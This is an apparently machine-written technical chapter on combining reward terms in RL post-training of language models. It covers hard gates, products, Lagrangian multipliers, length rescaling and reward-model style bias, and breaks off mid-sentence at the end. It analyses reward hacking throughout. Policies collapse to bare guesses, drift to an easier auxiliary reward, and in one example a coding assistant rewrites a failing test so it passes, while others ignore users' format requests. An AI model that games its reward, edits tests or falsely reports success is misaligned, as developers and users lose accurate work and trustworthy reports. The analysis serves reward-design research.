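Verma's (2026) *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, describes four failed attempts to normalise reward terms separately for an agent that answers questions by searching. The book calls the method GDPO, but it is Verma's own variant, not NVIDIA's. The five terms were answer accuracy, grounding in sources, search cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions.

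Verma attributes this to correlation between the rewards. Agents that search well tend to ground their answers well and also to spend more, so normalising the rewards separately produces updates that partly cancel. That explanation fits cost better than grounding, because two terms that reward the same rollouts reinforce each other after normalisation. Cost, however, penalises the searches that lead to good answers, and separate normalisation can make that penalty as large as the reward for accuracy. Verma's note that the accuracy signal was diluted in the fourth run supports this reading, since accuracy would be only one of five equally weighted terms.

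The evidence is very weak. The first two runs have no measured best score, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth showed no learning by about step 250. The last three also changed the reward terms, so only the first comes close to testing normalisation alone, and it has no score. The successful run that Verma compares them with had a reward gated on correctness and a separate technique to keep the policy from becoming too predictable. A fair test would keep both and change only the point at which normalisation happens.

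## Rewards that are paid only under a condition

A gated reward is one that a rollout earns only if it meets a condition, usually success on another reward. In the GDPO experiments, a length reward that counted only for correct answers preserved accuracy better than any reduction in the length reward's weight. Gating is one of several alternatives to a weighted sum. These alternatives differ mainly in how much a rollout earns when it passes one test and fails the other.

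### Four formulas and four outcomes

Let $R_P$ be the primary reward and $R_A$ the auxiliary reward, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If task success is primary and instruction following is auxiliary, the four rollouts of the running example cover every combination.

A hard gate adds the auxiliary reward only when the primary one is 1. The product and the minimum pay only when both are 1. The Lagrangian method starts from a constraint: maximise the average of $R_P$ while keeping the average of $R_A$ at or above a target $\tau$. It trains on $R_P + \nu R_A$ and adjusts the multiplier $\nu$ after every batch:

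$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \nu + a(\tau - \bar{R}_A)\big)$$

Here $\bar{R}_A$ is the batch's average auxiliary reward and $a$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while $\bar{R}_A$ is below the target and falls when it is above.

| Rule | Formula | D: fails both | C: auxiliary only | B: primary only | A: passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | $(R_P+R_A)/2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hard gate, $\lambda=1$ | $R_P(1+\lambda R_A)/(1+\lambda)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
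| Product | $R_P R_A$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | $\min(R_P,R_A)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lagrangian | $R_P+\nu R_A$ | 0 | $\nu$ | 1 | $1+\nu$ |

With the equal sum, GRPO gives both B and C an advantage of 0, although B fixed the bug and C did not. With the gate, A gets 1.31, B gets 0.26, and C and D get −0.78 each, so both correct edits become more probable. With the product or the minimum, A gets 1.5 and the others get −0.5. Training then discourages B's correct edit as strongly as D's malformed tool call, because B's reply had bullets.

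The Lagrangian reward with $\nu=0.5$ ranks the four rollouts sensibly, with B above C. But in a group with no correct edit, only the auxiliary reward varies, so standardisation cancels $\nu$ as it would any other weight.

### Why the easier behaviour wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking*, by researchers at the University of British Columbia and Amazon, analyses a single prompt to which the policy can respond in three ways. One response never earns either reward. An auxiliary-favouring response always earns the auxiliary reward $R_A$ and also earns the primary reward $R_P$ with probability $\eta$. A primary-favouring response earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. If it doesn't earn both, it earns $R_P$ alone with probability $\rho$ and nothing with probability $1-\rho$. The parameter $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ measures how often a serious attempt at the task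 succeeds.

Suppose the combined reward $f$ is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two scores doesn't change it, and that it pays more for one success than for none. Both kinds of response earn $f(1,1)$ with probability $\eta$. In the remaining cases the auxiliary-favouring response always has one success, while the primary-favouring response has one only with probability $\rho$. The auxiliary-favouring response therefore has a lead in average reward of

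$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

which is positive unless $\eta$ or $\rho$ equals 1. A rollout's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary-favouring response also has the higher average advantage, whatever the current policy. The researchers prove that its probability tends to 1 from any starting point.

A response that reliably earns the primary reward can still have a lower average reward than one that favours the auxiliary reward. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the primary-favouring response earns the primary reward 91% of the time, but its average under the equal sum is 0.505, against 0.55 for the auxiliary-favouring response. The researchers calculated the expected GRPO updates starting from a policy that gave the primary-favouring response a probability of 45% and the auxiliary-favouring one 5%. The policy first moved towards the primary-favouring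 response, then reversed, and after about 10,000 updates it chose the auxiliary-favouring response 99% of the time.

The proof concerns where training ends, which can take many updates to reach. In one calculation with $\eta=0.8$ and $\rho=0.5$, the takeover took a million updates. The proof also uses average updates, without sampling noise. It covers GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation, but not methods that standardise each term separately, such as GDPO. In the researchers' calculations for another such method, MO-GRPO, with $\rho=0.9$ and groups of eight, training also ended at the easier behaviour when $\eta$ was below about 0.18. Above that, the result depended on the starting policy.

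Whether this outcome is bad depends on what the developer values. If the true value of a response is $w_P R_P + w_A R_A$, the easier behaviour is worse only when $\rho w_P > w_A$. Suppose correctness is worth nine times as much as brevity, but serious attempts succeed only 5% of the time. The short reply is then better by the developer's own measure, because a serious attempt is worth on average only $0.05 \times 9 = 0.45$ times as much.

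### What the gate changes

The researchers fix this with the hard gate in the table, which they call Trust-Anchored Gating. If the anchor, the reward that controls the gate, is $R_P$, a response that earns only $R_A$ scores 0, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. The primary-favouring response now leads by $(1-\eta)\rho/(1+\lambda)$ on average. That lead is positive for every $\lambda$ as long as serious attempts sometimes succeed, and the researchers prove that the policy converges to the primary-favouring response. In the calculation above, convergence took 395 updates.

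The gated reward is still higher for passing both tests than for passing only the primary one, so it favors brief correct answers over long correct ones. Because $\eta$ is fixed in the model, the theorem doesn't show that the policy will learn to give brief correct answers, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Mathematics with a brevity reward

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. The primary reward was for a correct final answer. The auxiliary reward was either for using fewer than 200 tokens or for giving a negative final answer. The negative-answer reward imitates a flaw in a grader. It is almost incompatible with the primary reward because only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table shows pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems that a model solved in at least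 one of four attempts.

| Reward | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answer | 4B, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
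| Gate, $\lambda=1$ | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the equal sum and the brevity reward, both models learned to write about nine tokens per response, just an answer template with a guessed number. With the gate, the 4B model averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than after training on correctness alone, and lost 5.3 points of pass@4. The smaller model's responses were 33% shorter, and it lost 2.8 points. With the gate, 33.2% of the 4B model's responses were both short and correct, compared with 20.7% with the sum and 11.8% with correctness alone.

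The length limit helps explain the low scores before training. Responses could have at most 512 tokens, and the untrained models averaged 479 and 497, so many of their solutions must have been cut off before the answer. Part of the gain from training on correctness alone probably came from learning to finish within the limit. The cutoff also explains how the 4B model could score higher with nine-token guesses than it did before training.

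After gated training, 38.6% of the 1.7B model's responses were short and wrong, so the gate didn't confine brevity to correct answers either. A policy that learns to be brief on problems it can solve evidently also becomes somewhat briefer on problems it can't. Single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as $\lambda$ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0% when only correctness was rewarded.

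### How the other rules failed

The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed with the brevity reward at both model sizes. With the negative-answer reward, they worked on the 4B model (0.616) but failed completely on the 1.7B model (0.040). One plausible reason is that GRPO cancels the small weight in groups without a correct answer, and the larger model has fewer such groups because it solves more problems. On the 1.7B model, training ended with nearly 100% negative answers at every auxiliary weight the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 0.5.

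The minimum had the opposite pattern. With the negative-answer reward, it reached 0.387 on the 1.7B model but only 0.051 on the 4B model. The minimum gives no reward for a correct positive answer, so the policy can earn a reward on only about one problem in twenty and loses nothing by giving a negative answer on the rest. The 4B model learned to do this, giving negative answers 76% of the time. The 1.7B model kept solving problems but learned less than it did when trained on correctness alone.

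With the brevity reward, the minimum led models of both sizes to give nine-token guesses. Under 1% of the untrained models' responses were both short and correct, and a correct 300-token solution received no reward, so a lucky guess was one of the easiest ways to get any.

The Lagrangian run started with a multiplier of 0.5 and a target of 50% short (or negative) responses. Once the policy exceeded the target, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps. The rest of the run trained on correctness alone, but accuracy didn't recover. A policy that almost always writes a bare guess rarely samples a worked solution, so correctness training has few worked solutions to reinforce. These runs constrained the auxiliary reward. A developer could instead constrain correctness and maximise brevity, but the researchers didn't test this.

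A KL penalty for drift didn't solve the problem. The sum still collapsed at a coefficient of 0.01, and the model hardly learned at a coefficient of 1.

### Programs, larger models and Llama

For programs, the primary reward was for passing every test and the auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. On the 4B model, pass@4 was 0.593 with correctness alone, 0.350 with the sum of the two rewards and 0.595 with the gate. Gated training also cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. In a harsher version, only programs that exited within 3 milliseconds earned the auxiliary reward, and no correct program was that fast. The 1.7B model's pass@4 fell to zero with the sum but stayed at 0.335 with the gate. The test set had only 185 problems, so small differences in these scores are weak evidence.

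A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the sum of the correctness and negative-answer rewards, matched the correctness-only run for most of training, then fell to 4.4% accuracy. A developer who stopped the run early would have thought the sum was safe. With the gate, accuracy was 71.1%, about the same as with correctness alone.

The gate's advantage was much smaller for two Llama models trained with a brevity reward. Their single-attempt accuracy was 76.6% after training on correctness alone. Adding the brevity reward with the gate still lowered it to 65.7% on the 3B model and 62.7% on the 8B model, while accuracy with the Lagrangian reward stayed above 60% on both. On the 8B model, even the sum and the minimum kept accuracy between 55% and 62%, because the policy learned to fit its reasoning within the 128-token limit instead of guessing without it.

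Each of these auxiliary rewards is a single threshold that the researchers added for the experiment. They are unlike a model judge of tone, whose scores are graded and noisy.

### Choosing the anchor

A developer usually knows which reward matters most. For cases where that is unclear, *Multi-Reward Hacking* proposes a test. Starting from the same untrained policy $\pi_0$, the developer trains on each reward alone for 300 steps and measures how far the policy moves. The measure is the KL divergence from the untrained model, divided by the average number of tokens:

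$$d_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\log \pi_k(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[|y|\big]}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy after training on reward $k$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. The reward with the smallest $d_k$ becomes the anchor. The developer then discards the test policies and starts the real training from $\pi_0$.

The idea is that the untrained model almost never writes shortcut answers, such as a bare template for every question. Training on a reward that has such a shortcut makes these answers common, so the average log-ratio over them is large. On the 4B model, the brevity reward moved the policy by 4.18 per token and the correctness reward by 1.01. The test selected the correctness reward in every setting, with ratios between 2.8 and 23.

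Averaging over the untrained model's text instead would miss the shortcut, since that text hardly ever contains it. Measured that way, the 4B model moved only 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so the test would have given the wrong anchor.

Low drift shows that a behaviour was already common, not that it is important. If the untrained coding assistant is usually warm but rarely fixes a bug, a warmth reward might change it less than the test suite does. Warmth would then become the anchor under the drift test, and correct edits would earn a reward only in warm replies. The researchers acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the developer's real goal.

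### The search agent

Verma's search agent failed in a similar way when its reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The accuracy term was an F1 score, from 0 to 1, for the answer's overlap with the correct one. The other terms rewarded grounding and penalized search cost, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

At about step 500, the agent's answers matched the reference exactly on roughly 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent's grounding score of about 88% and its rate of about one search per question made it look careful and efficient, even though its answers were getting worse. Around step 1,302, its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

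Verma replaced the sum with a gated reward:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B$$

Here $F$ is the F1 score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $B$ is the weighted total of the four behaviour terms. The weight on the behaviour terms is 0 at $F=0$, 0.31 at $F=0.5$ and 0.73 at $F=1$. Verma reports that with this weighting, the agent stopped trading accuracy for behaviour points.

The second collapse rules out the length limit as the cause, but it doesn't prove that the sum caused it. Verma later tested this more directly by removing only the gate from the repaired setup. The agent did not collapse, but it got worse. Removing all four behaviour terms was more damaging. The agent began to make far too many tool calls, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. For this agent, training on accuracy alone was not a safe alternative, because the auxiliary terms were useful as well as dangerous.

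A smooth gate gives a half-right answer some credit for good grounding, so the agent gets feedback on its behaviour before it can answer perfectly. Verma argues for a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient training doesn't need this, since the formula differentiates only the log-probabilities and uses the reward as a number.

Multiplying penalties by the gate also means that an agent with a completely wrong answer receives no penalty for malformed calls or repeated searches. And if the penalties are large enough to push $B$ below about −1.08, a perfect answer gets a lower reward than a slightly worse one. A developer who wants to discourage bad tool calls in every rollout has to keep that penalty outside the gate.

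### Products for graded rewards

A pass-or-fail reward makes it obvious when to open the gate. A reward model's score doesn't, and a developer has to either pick a threshold or let the gate open gradually. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compare the two. Their method, group relative reward rescaling (GR3), multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer:

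$$\hat{R}_i = R_i S_i, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$, $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the factor depends on the group's average, a response of a given length is penalized less on a hard problem that needs long solutions.

For a pass-or-fail task reward, this product is the same as a hard gate. If a gated reward adds the penalty $S_i-1$ only when $R_i=1$, a failed response gets 0 under both rules and a successful one gets $1+(S_i-1)=S_i$. The gate in *Multi-Reward Hacking* also has this form, with a factor of 1 for a short response and $1/(1+\lambda)$ for a long one. The plain product in the first table penalizes long responses more, because its factor for them is 0.

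With graded rewards the two rules differ. Li and colleagues show how by subtracting the group average, as GRPO does:

$$RS-\mathbb{E}[RS] = R\,(S-\mu_S) + \mu_S\,(R-\mu_R) - \operatorname{Cov}(R,S)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of length weighted by the task reward, so length hardly matters for a poor response and matters fully for a good one. In a sum $R+\lambda S$, the corresponding term is $\lambda(S-\mu_S)$, so length has the same weight for every response.

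Applying a penalty or bonus only above a threshold makes the total reward jump at that threshold. Suppose a length penalty of 0.3 applies only if a response's task reward is above 0.5. A response that scores 0.49 keeps its full reward, but one that scores 0.51 ends up with 0.21, so the better response earns less. With a bonus, the total reward would jump upwards, and a small error in the judge's score could decide whether a response gets the bonus.

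Li and colleagues tested several thresholds when training chat models with a reward model. Every threshold led to a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and to shorter responses than the untrained model's. The product matched GRPO's task reward while controlling length. They attribute the thresholds' worse results to the jumps in reward. If the threshold runs used the same $\alpha$ as their main chat experiments, 0.00133, the jump for a response of average length would be only about 0.001. A jump that small could matter only in groups with nearly equal rewards, where standardisation magnifies small differences.

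The next table gives scores from the main experiments, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Test and model | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, Qwen3-8B | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
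| AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

The last two rows are chat benchmarks. GR3 produced much shorter responses than GRPO in all four rows and scored lower only on LiveCodeBench, by 0.8 points. Ordinary GRPO lowered the 4B model's score on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. This suggests that the policy had been earning reward by writing more.

### When every response passes

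A gate stops GRPO from rewarding brevity in groups where every answer is wrong, but not in groups where every answer is right. If four rollouts are all correct and only one is short, standardisation cancels $\lambda$, giving the short one an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5. Training therefore makes three correct solutions less probable because they are longer.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for GR3. When nearly all responses in a group have the top score, at least one of them must get a negative or zero advantage, and reducing $\alpha$ doesn't prevent this. They therefore drop groups in which every response has the top score. For the remaining groups, they choose the largest $\alpha$ that almost always gives a top-scoring response of average length an advantage of at least zero. This was 0.33 in the mathematics runs. With $\alpha=1$, responses became much shorter but accuracy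 improved less.

This cancelling may explain why changing $\lambda$ sixteenfold had so little effect on the 1.7B model. The size of the bonus matters only in groups with at least three different rewards.

### Gating on format first

Developers don't always gate on the reward they care about most. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model on mathematics and programming problems with verifiers. The reward has four parts:

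1. The response must have exactly one marked thinking section, followed by an answer in the required form. A mathematical answer must be in a box and a program must be in a code block. If any of this is missing, the reward is 0 and grading stops. Otherwise the response earns 0.1.
2. A correct answer earns another 0.9. For mathematics, a program compares the boxed answer with the reference. For code, the program must pass 20 randomly chosen tests.
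3. A penalty grows from 0 to 0.1 as the response approaches the maximum length.
4. The response earns 0.1 if a classifier finds that the problem, the thinking and the answer are all in the same language.

Here, a response must be formatted correctly before its answer can earn a reward, because the verifier can't grade an answer it can't find. Format is also easy to learn, so most responses soon meet this condition.

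The length and language terms apply whether or not the answer is correct, and a wrong answer can earn up to 0.2. The worst correct answer in the right format earns 0.9, so the small terms can't make up for a wrong answer. This gap has no effect when every answer in a group is wrong, and ordinary GRPO would then scale up the language bonus by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Mistral avoids this by subtracting only the group's mean and then normalising over a larger batch. Before the batch step, if only one of four wrong answers is in a consistent language, that answer gets 0.075. A single correct answer among three wrong ones gets 0.675 if everything else is equal.

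Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages to make the language bonus meaningful. Without language constraints, early models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. *Magistral* reports that the trained model closely followed the user's language and kept its performance on reasoning tasks. The small ungated bonus thus did not cause a collapse on a hard task, but it was also highly compatible with correct answers, because a model can solve a problem in French about as directly as in a mixture of languages. A strict length limit, by contrast, can rule out the solution altogether.

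### When nothing passes the gate

With the hard date bug, most groups of eight rollouts contain no correct edit. A gate on task success gives every rollout in those groups a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from them. This is the intended effect when the gated reward is for warmth or brevity. But gating a reward for valid tool calls this way is a mistake, because the assistant can't fix the bug without a valid call, and rewarding such calls could make success more likely.

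Some of the extra rewards that helped Dream-Coder, the code model that seldom earned its main reward, must have applied before the model solved the task. Developers therefore need to separate rewards for steps towards the goal, which should stay outside the gate, from rewards for how a finished solution looks. Magistral's scheme follows this order by rewarding format before correctness.

Verma gives the same warning about gates on correctness and suggests fine-tuning on demonstrations first, giving partial credit for the main task, or starting with easier problems. With partial credit, however, code that passes the easy tests but leaves the bug in place can receive much of the style reward if the gate depends on the share of tests passed.

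### When the verifier is wrong

A gate makes every other reward depend on the primary verifier, so the verifier's mistakes affect those rewards too. Suppose the coding assistant changes the failing test so that it passes, then describes its work in a bulleted list. Under the equal sum, it earns 0.5, the same as an honest failed attempt described in a plain paragraph. Under the gate, it still earns 0.5, but the honest attempt earns nothing. The opposite error also does more harm under the gate, because a correct fix that an unreliable test rejects loses its style and instruction rewards as well.

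The experiments in *Multi-Reward Hacking* don't measure this risk, because the researchers put the deliberate flaw in the auxiliary reward and kept correctness as the anchor. Their method for choosing an anchor assumes that at least one reward has no rare shortcut. If every reward has one, the test can only find the reward with the smallest drift.

A verifier that checks only the final answer also passes lucky guesses, and a length reward strengthens the incentive to guess. Suppose a bare guess is right with probability $g$, and a full solution, which is always too long for the bonus, is right with probability $p$. Under the gate, guessing earns $g$ on average and solving earns $p/(1+\lambda)$, so guessing earns more whenever $\lambda > p/g - 1$. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that both kinds of response have the same chance of earning both rewards.

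In one control experiment, Llama-3.2-3B reached only 20.1% accuracy on the hard mathematics problems when trained on correctness alone. When trained on the sum, it wrote about eight tokens and still got 17.2% right. At those rates, guessing would earn a higher average reward under the gate than long solutions for any $\lambda$ above about 0.17, and the experiments used 1. Accuracy with the gate was 17.9%, almost no improvement over the sum. A developer can reduce the reward for guessing with a smaller $\lambda$, but checking the reasoning or using problems whose answers are hard to guess would address the cause.

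### When no goal comes first

Gating requires the developer to rank the rewards. The paper that proposed the gate lists this as a limitation and leaves open what to do with several primary rewards or none. If instruction following and warmth matter equally, gating warmth on instruction following is lopsided, because a cold reply that follows the instructions still earns a reward and a warm reply that doesn't earns none. With graded scores, taking the minimum or product of the two treats them equally and can favour a balanced reply. With pass-or-fail scores, both rules give no reward until a rollout passes every criterion, which is how the minimum failed in the mathematics experiments.

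Success quickly becomes rare as strict requirements are added. If a rollout must pass three independent checks and passes each 30% of the time, it passes all three 2.7% of the time. About 80% of groups of eight then contain no rollout that passes all three. A developer can gate on one check and add the others as graded bonuses, but this brings back the need to rank the requirements.

Some behaviour also matters most when the primary goal fails. If the coding assistant can't fix the bug, the user needs to be told plainly that the test still fails. With a gate on task success, an honest report of failure and a false claim of success get the same reward if the test suite rejects both edits. The reward for honest reporting therefore has to be outside the gate. On hard prompts, it may then be the only reward the assistant can get, and the assistant could learn to report failure before seriously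 trying to fix the bug.

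## Style rewards against instruction following

A style reward can train a model to ignore what a user asked for, while an instruction reward can train it to obey so narrowly that its reply is almost empty. In both cases the scorer ignores part of the prompt, either the user's instructions about form (the style judge) or the question (the verifier).

### A reward for plain prose

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant wants plain prose by default. A reply in plain prose earns a style reward of 0.5 on every prompt, and any other reply earns 0. A user asks for a table of the failing tests. A reply with the table earns the instruction reward and no style reward, while a prose reply earns only the style reward.

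If the instruction reward is 1.0, the table earns 1.0 and the prose 0.5, so training favours following the instruction. If the instruction reward is 0.4, the table earns 0.1 less than the prose, so training teaches the assistant to disobey. In a group of two tables and two prose replies, GRPO gives each table an advantage of 0.87 in the first case and −0.87 in the second. The advantages are the same size because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, which removes the difference between a lead of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1.

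Even an instruction reward of 1.0 doesn't always stop the style reward from reinforcing prose, because attempts at a table can fail. A group might contain one complete table, two tables that get no reward because they lack a column the user wanted, and one prose reply. Without the style reward, the complete table gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. With it, the complete table gets 1.31, the faulty tables get −0.78 each and the prose reply gets 0.26. Training therefore makes the prose reply more probable, even though it never attempted a table. An attempt at a table gets a higher average reward than prose only if it succeeds more than half the time.

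Standardising each term separately, as GDPO does, makes the problem worse here because it removes the difference in size between 1.0 and 0.5, which the developer was relying on. With two tables and two prose replies, the two terms cancel at equal weights.

The average style score barely changes when an assistant ignores requests for a format. If one prompt in fifty asks for a table, an assistant that always writes prose averages 0.50 on style, and one that writes the table when asked averages 0.49. A developer therefore has to measure instruction following separately on the prompts that ask for a format.

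### Three repairs

One fix is to give the judge the user's instructions and have it score only what they leave open. If the user asks for a table, the judge would ignore the choice between table and prose and might score the clarity of the wording. Another fix is to gate the style reward, adding it only if the reply does what the user asked. The developer can also state the style target in the prompt, for example "use plain prose unless the user asks for another format", and reward replies for meeting whichever target applies.

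The next table gives the reward for a table reply, then for a prose reply, if they are equal in everything else.

| Rule | Instruction reward of 1.0 | Instruction reward of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose reward on every prompt | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Judge disregards format when the user chose it | 1.0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 |
| Gate on obedience | 1.0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 1.5 / 0 | 0.9 / 0 |

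All three repairs put the table first at either instruction reward, but they fail in different ways.

The gate doesn't change the judge's preference for prose. Every table gets a style score of 0, so the style reward doesn't distinguish a clear table from a cluttered one. If the judge gives partial credit for some prose, the assistant can learn to pad its tables with paragraphs. The gate also needs a verifier that recognises the request. If the user writes "lay it out like last time" and no verifier covers that, every reply passes the gate and prose scores 0.5 higher than the requested table.

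A judge that receives the whole prompt can recognise many loosely worded requests, but it will miss some. If it misses the request with probability $m$ each time it scores a reply, prose gains $0.5m$ on average. With an instruction reward of 0.4, the table still scores higher on average as long as $m$ is below 0.8, which is a very low standard for a judge. But a model judge that misses the request when scoring one reply will probably miss it for every reply in the group, and on those prompts training still favours prose.

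If each training prompt states its style target, the program that builds the prompts can also set the matching check, so no separate step has to detect the request. The targets must vary, because if every training prompt asks for plain prose, the assistant can ignore the request and write plain prose regardless. The developer also has to keep the target in the prompt after release, because training taught the assistant to follow a stated target and gave it no preference for prose without one. A sensible approach is to use varied, stated targets on generated prompts and a judge that sees the full prompt on real conversations.

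### Em dashes in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's use of the em dash is the best-known style habit to persist despite instructions. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to* reports that the chatbot kept using em dashes even when a user's custom instructions forbade them. heise online's *Sam Altman* adds that OpenAI knew of the problem and had not been able to solve it. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now obeyed the custom instruction. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* points out that the same request in an ordinary prompt might still fail.

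The default habit continued after this fix. In June 2026, *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) still described the dash as a common connector in text from ChatGPT and Claude. Drucker interviewed Mustafa Ocal, who researches detecting AI-generated writing at Florida International University and attributes the overuse to how models are trained and predict text.

A style reward that ignores the prompt would produce this pattern, but none of these reports traces the habit to one. Learning to predict dash-heavy text can explain why a model uses dashes by default. It explains less well why the model keeps using them after an explicit request not to, although a strong enough habit might also persist despite an instruction that was rare in training.

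### Style bias in reward models

Even a developer who never writes a style reward can end up with one that ignores the prompt, because learned reward models have stylistic biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that give higher scores to bullet lists than to prose, even where prose suits the question better, and to longer replies even when the extra length adds nothing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five such biases and measures them with simple counts, such as the number of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks or bold markers.

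Researchers test whether a reward model favors style over correctness by comparing right and wrong responses written in different styles. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how the benchmark RM-Bench does this. It starts from pairs of a right and a wrong response. A language model rewrites each response in two plainer styles, so that each has a short version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the hard comparisons, the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

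*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a similar test from human votes. It selects pairs of responses in which one is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and uses at least as much Markdown, then keeps the pairs where people preferred the shorter response.

Reward models can be biased against length as well as towards it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on correct answers to school mathematics problems, padded to an average of 477 words without becoming wrong. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older type of network, favoured the padding, while state-of-the-art reward models could overcorrect and penalise it. Either bias causes problems when a user has asked for a particular length.

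Removing the correlation between reward and length doesn't fully solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two attempts, one that balanced the data and one that gave length its own output in the reward model. Both lowered the correlation but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Reward models also rely on several correlated features at once, so a policy that no longer gains reward from length can turn to another feature, such as bold text. A rubric can also reintroduce a reward for length. In one set of rubrics that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, criteria that check whether something is present made up 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses satisfied more of them.

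One remedy is to set a separate length target for each prompt. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained three models to write step-by-step instructions, using a model judge to look for errors serious enough to defeat the goal. They added a check of the step format and a reward for staying near the length of a reference answer. With the length reward, outputs stayed close to the reference length and benchmark scores rose by 10 to 13 points. Two outside judges also found a gain. Without the length reward, outputs grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times the reference length, and the judge's scores rose, which Chang and colleagues attribute to length gaming.

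RM-Bench treats format as a distraction from the right answer, but when a user asks for a table, a correct reply has to include one. A developer can test whether a judge accounts for such requests by having it score the same two replies with and without the request for a table, then checking that its preference changes.

### An instruction reward that ignores the question

A program can easily check many instructions about form, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Researchers call such instructions constraints, to distinguish them from the request itself. IFEval, the usual test of whether models follow them, has 25 constraint templates. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argued that most models had overfitted to these templates and introduced a harder test, IFBench, with 58 new templates and 300 prompts.

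They also trained models with a method called IF-RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for instruction following. They took requests from a public fine-tuning dataset and appended up to five or six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's templates and 29 new training templates. Most runs used about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The policy wrote 16 responses per prompt, and GRPO updated it with this reward:

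$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the verifier's score for constraint $i$, $m_i$ is a multiplier, and $w_i$ is a weight. Nothing in the formula depends on the request.

Tülu 3 8B, an open model already trained with DPO, improved in accuracy from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. It kept most of its abilities, with scores falling only from 84.3 to 83.2 in school mathematics and from 68.7 to 66.4 in general knowledge. But it gave worse answers to ordinary questions, and its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares chat replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

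Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example. The model had to say how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, in a response with at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four keywords and five uses of the word "interview". It repeatedly wrote the required words in bold and never mentioned flowers.

Pairing constraints with prompts at random makes such replies more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues had people check that each constraint in IFBench suited its prompt, but for the training prompts they describe only a check that the constraints don't contradict each other. They also found that training with more constraints per prompt improved constraint scores, even though the tests use at most two or three. The training recipe that scores best on the tests may therefore also make it hardest to answer the prompt while meeting the constraints.

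### Adding a preference model

To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model. If $S$ is its score for a response, the final reward is

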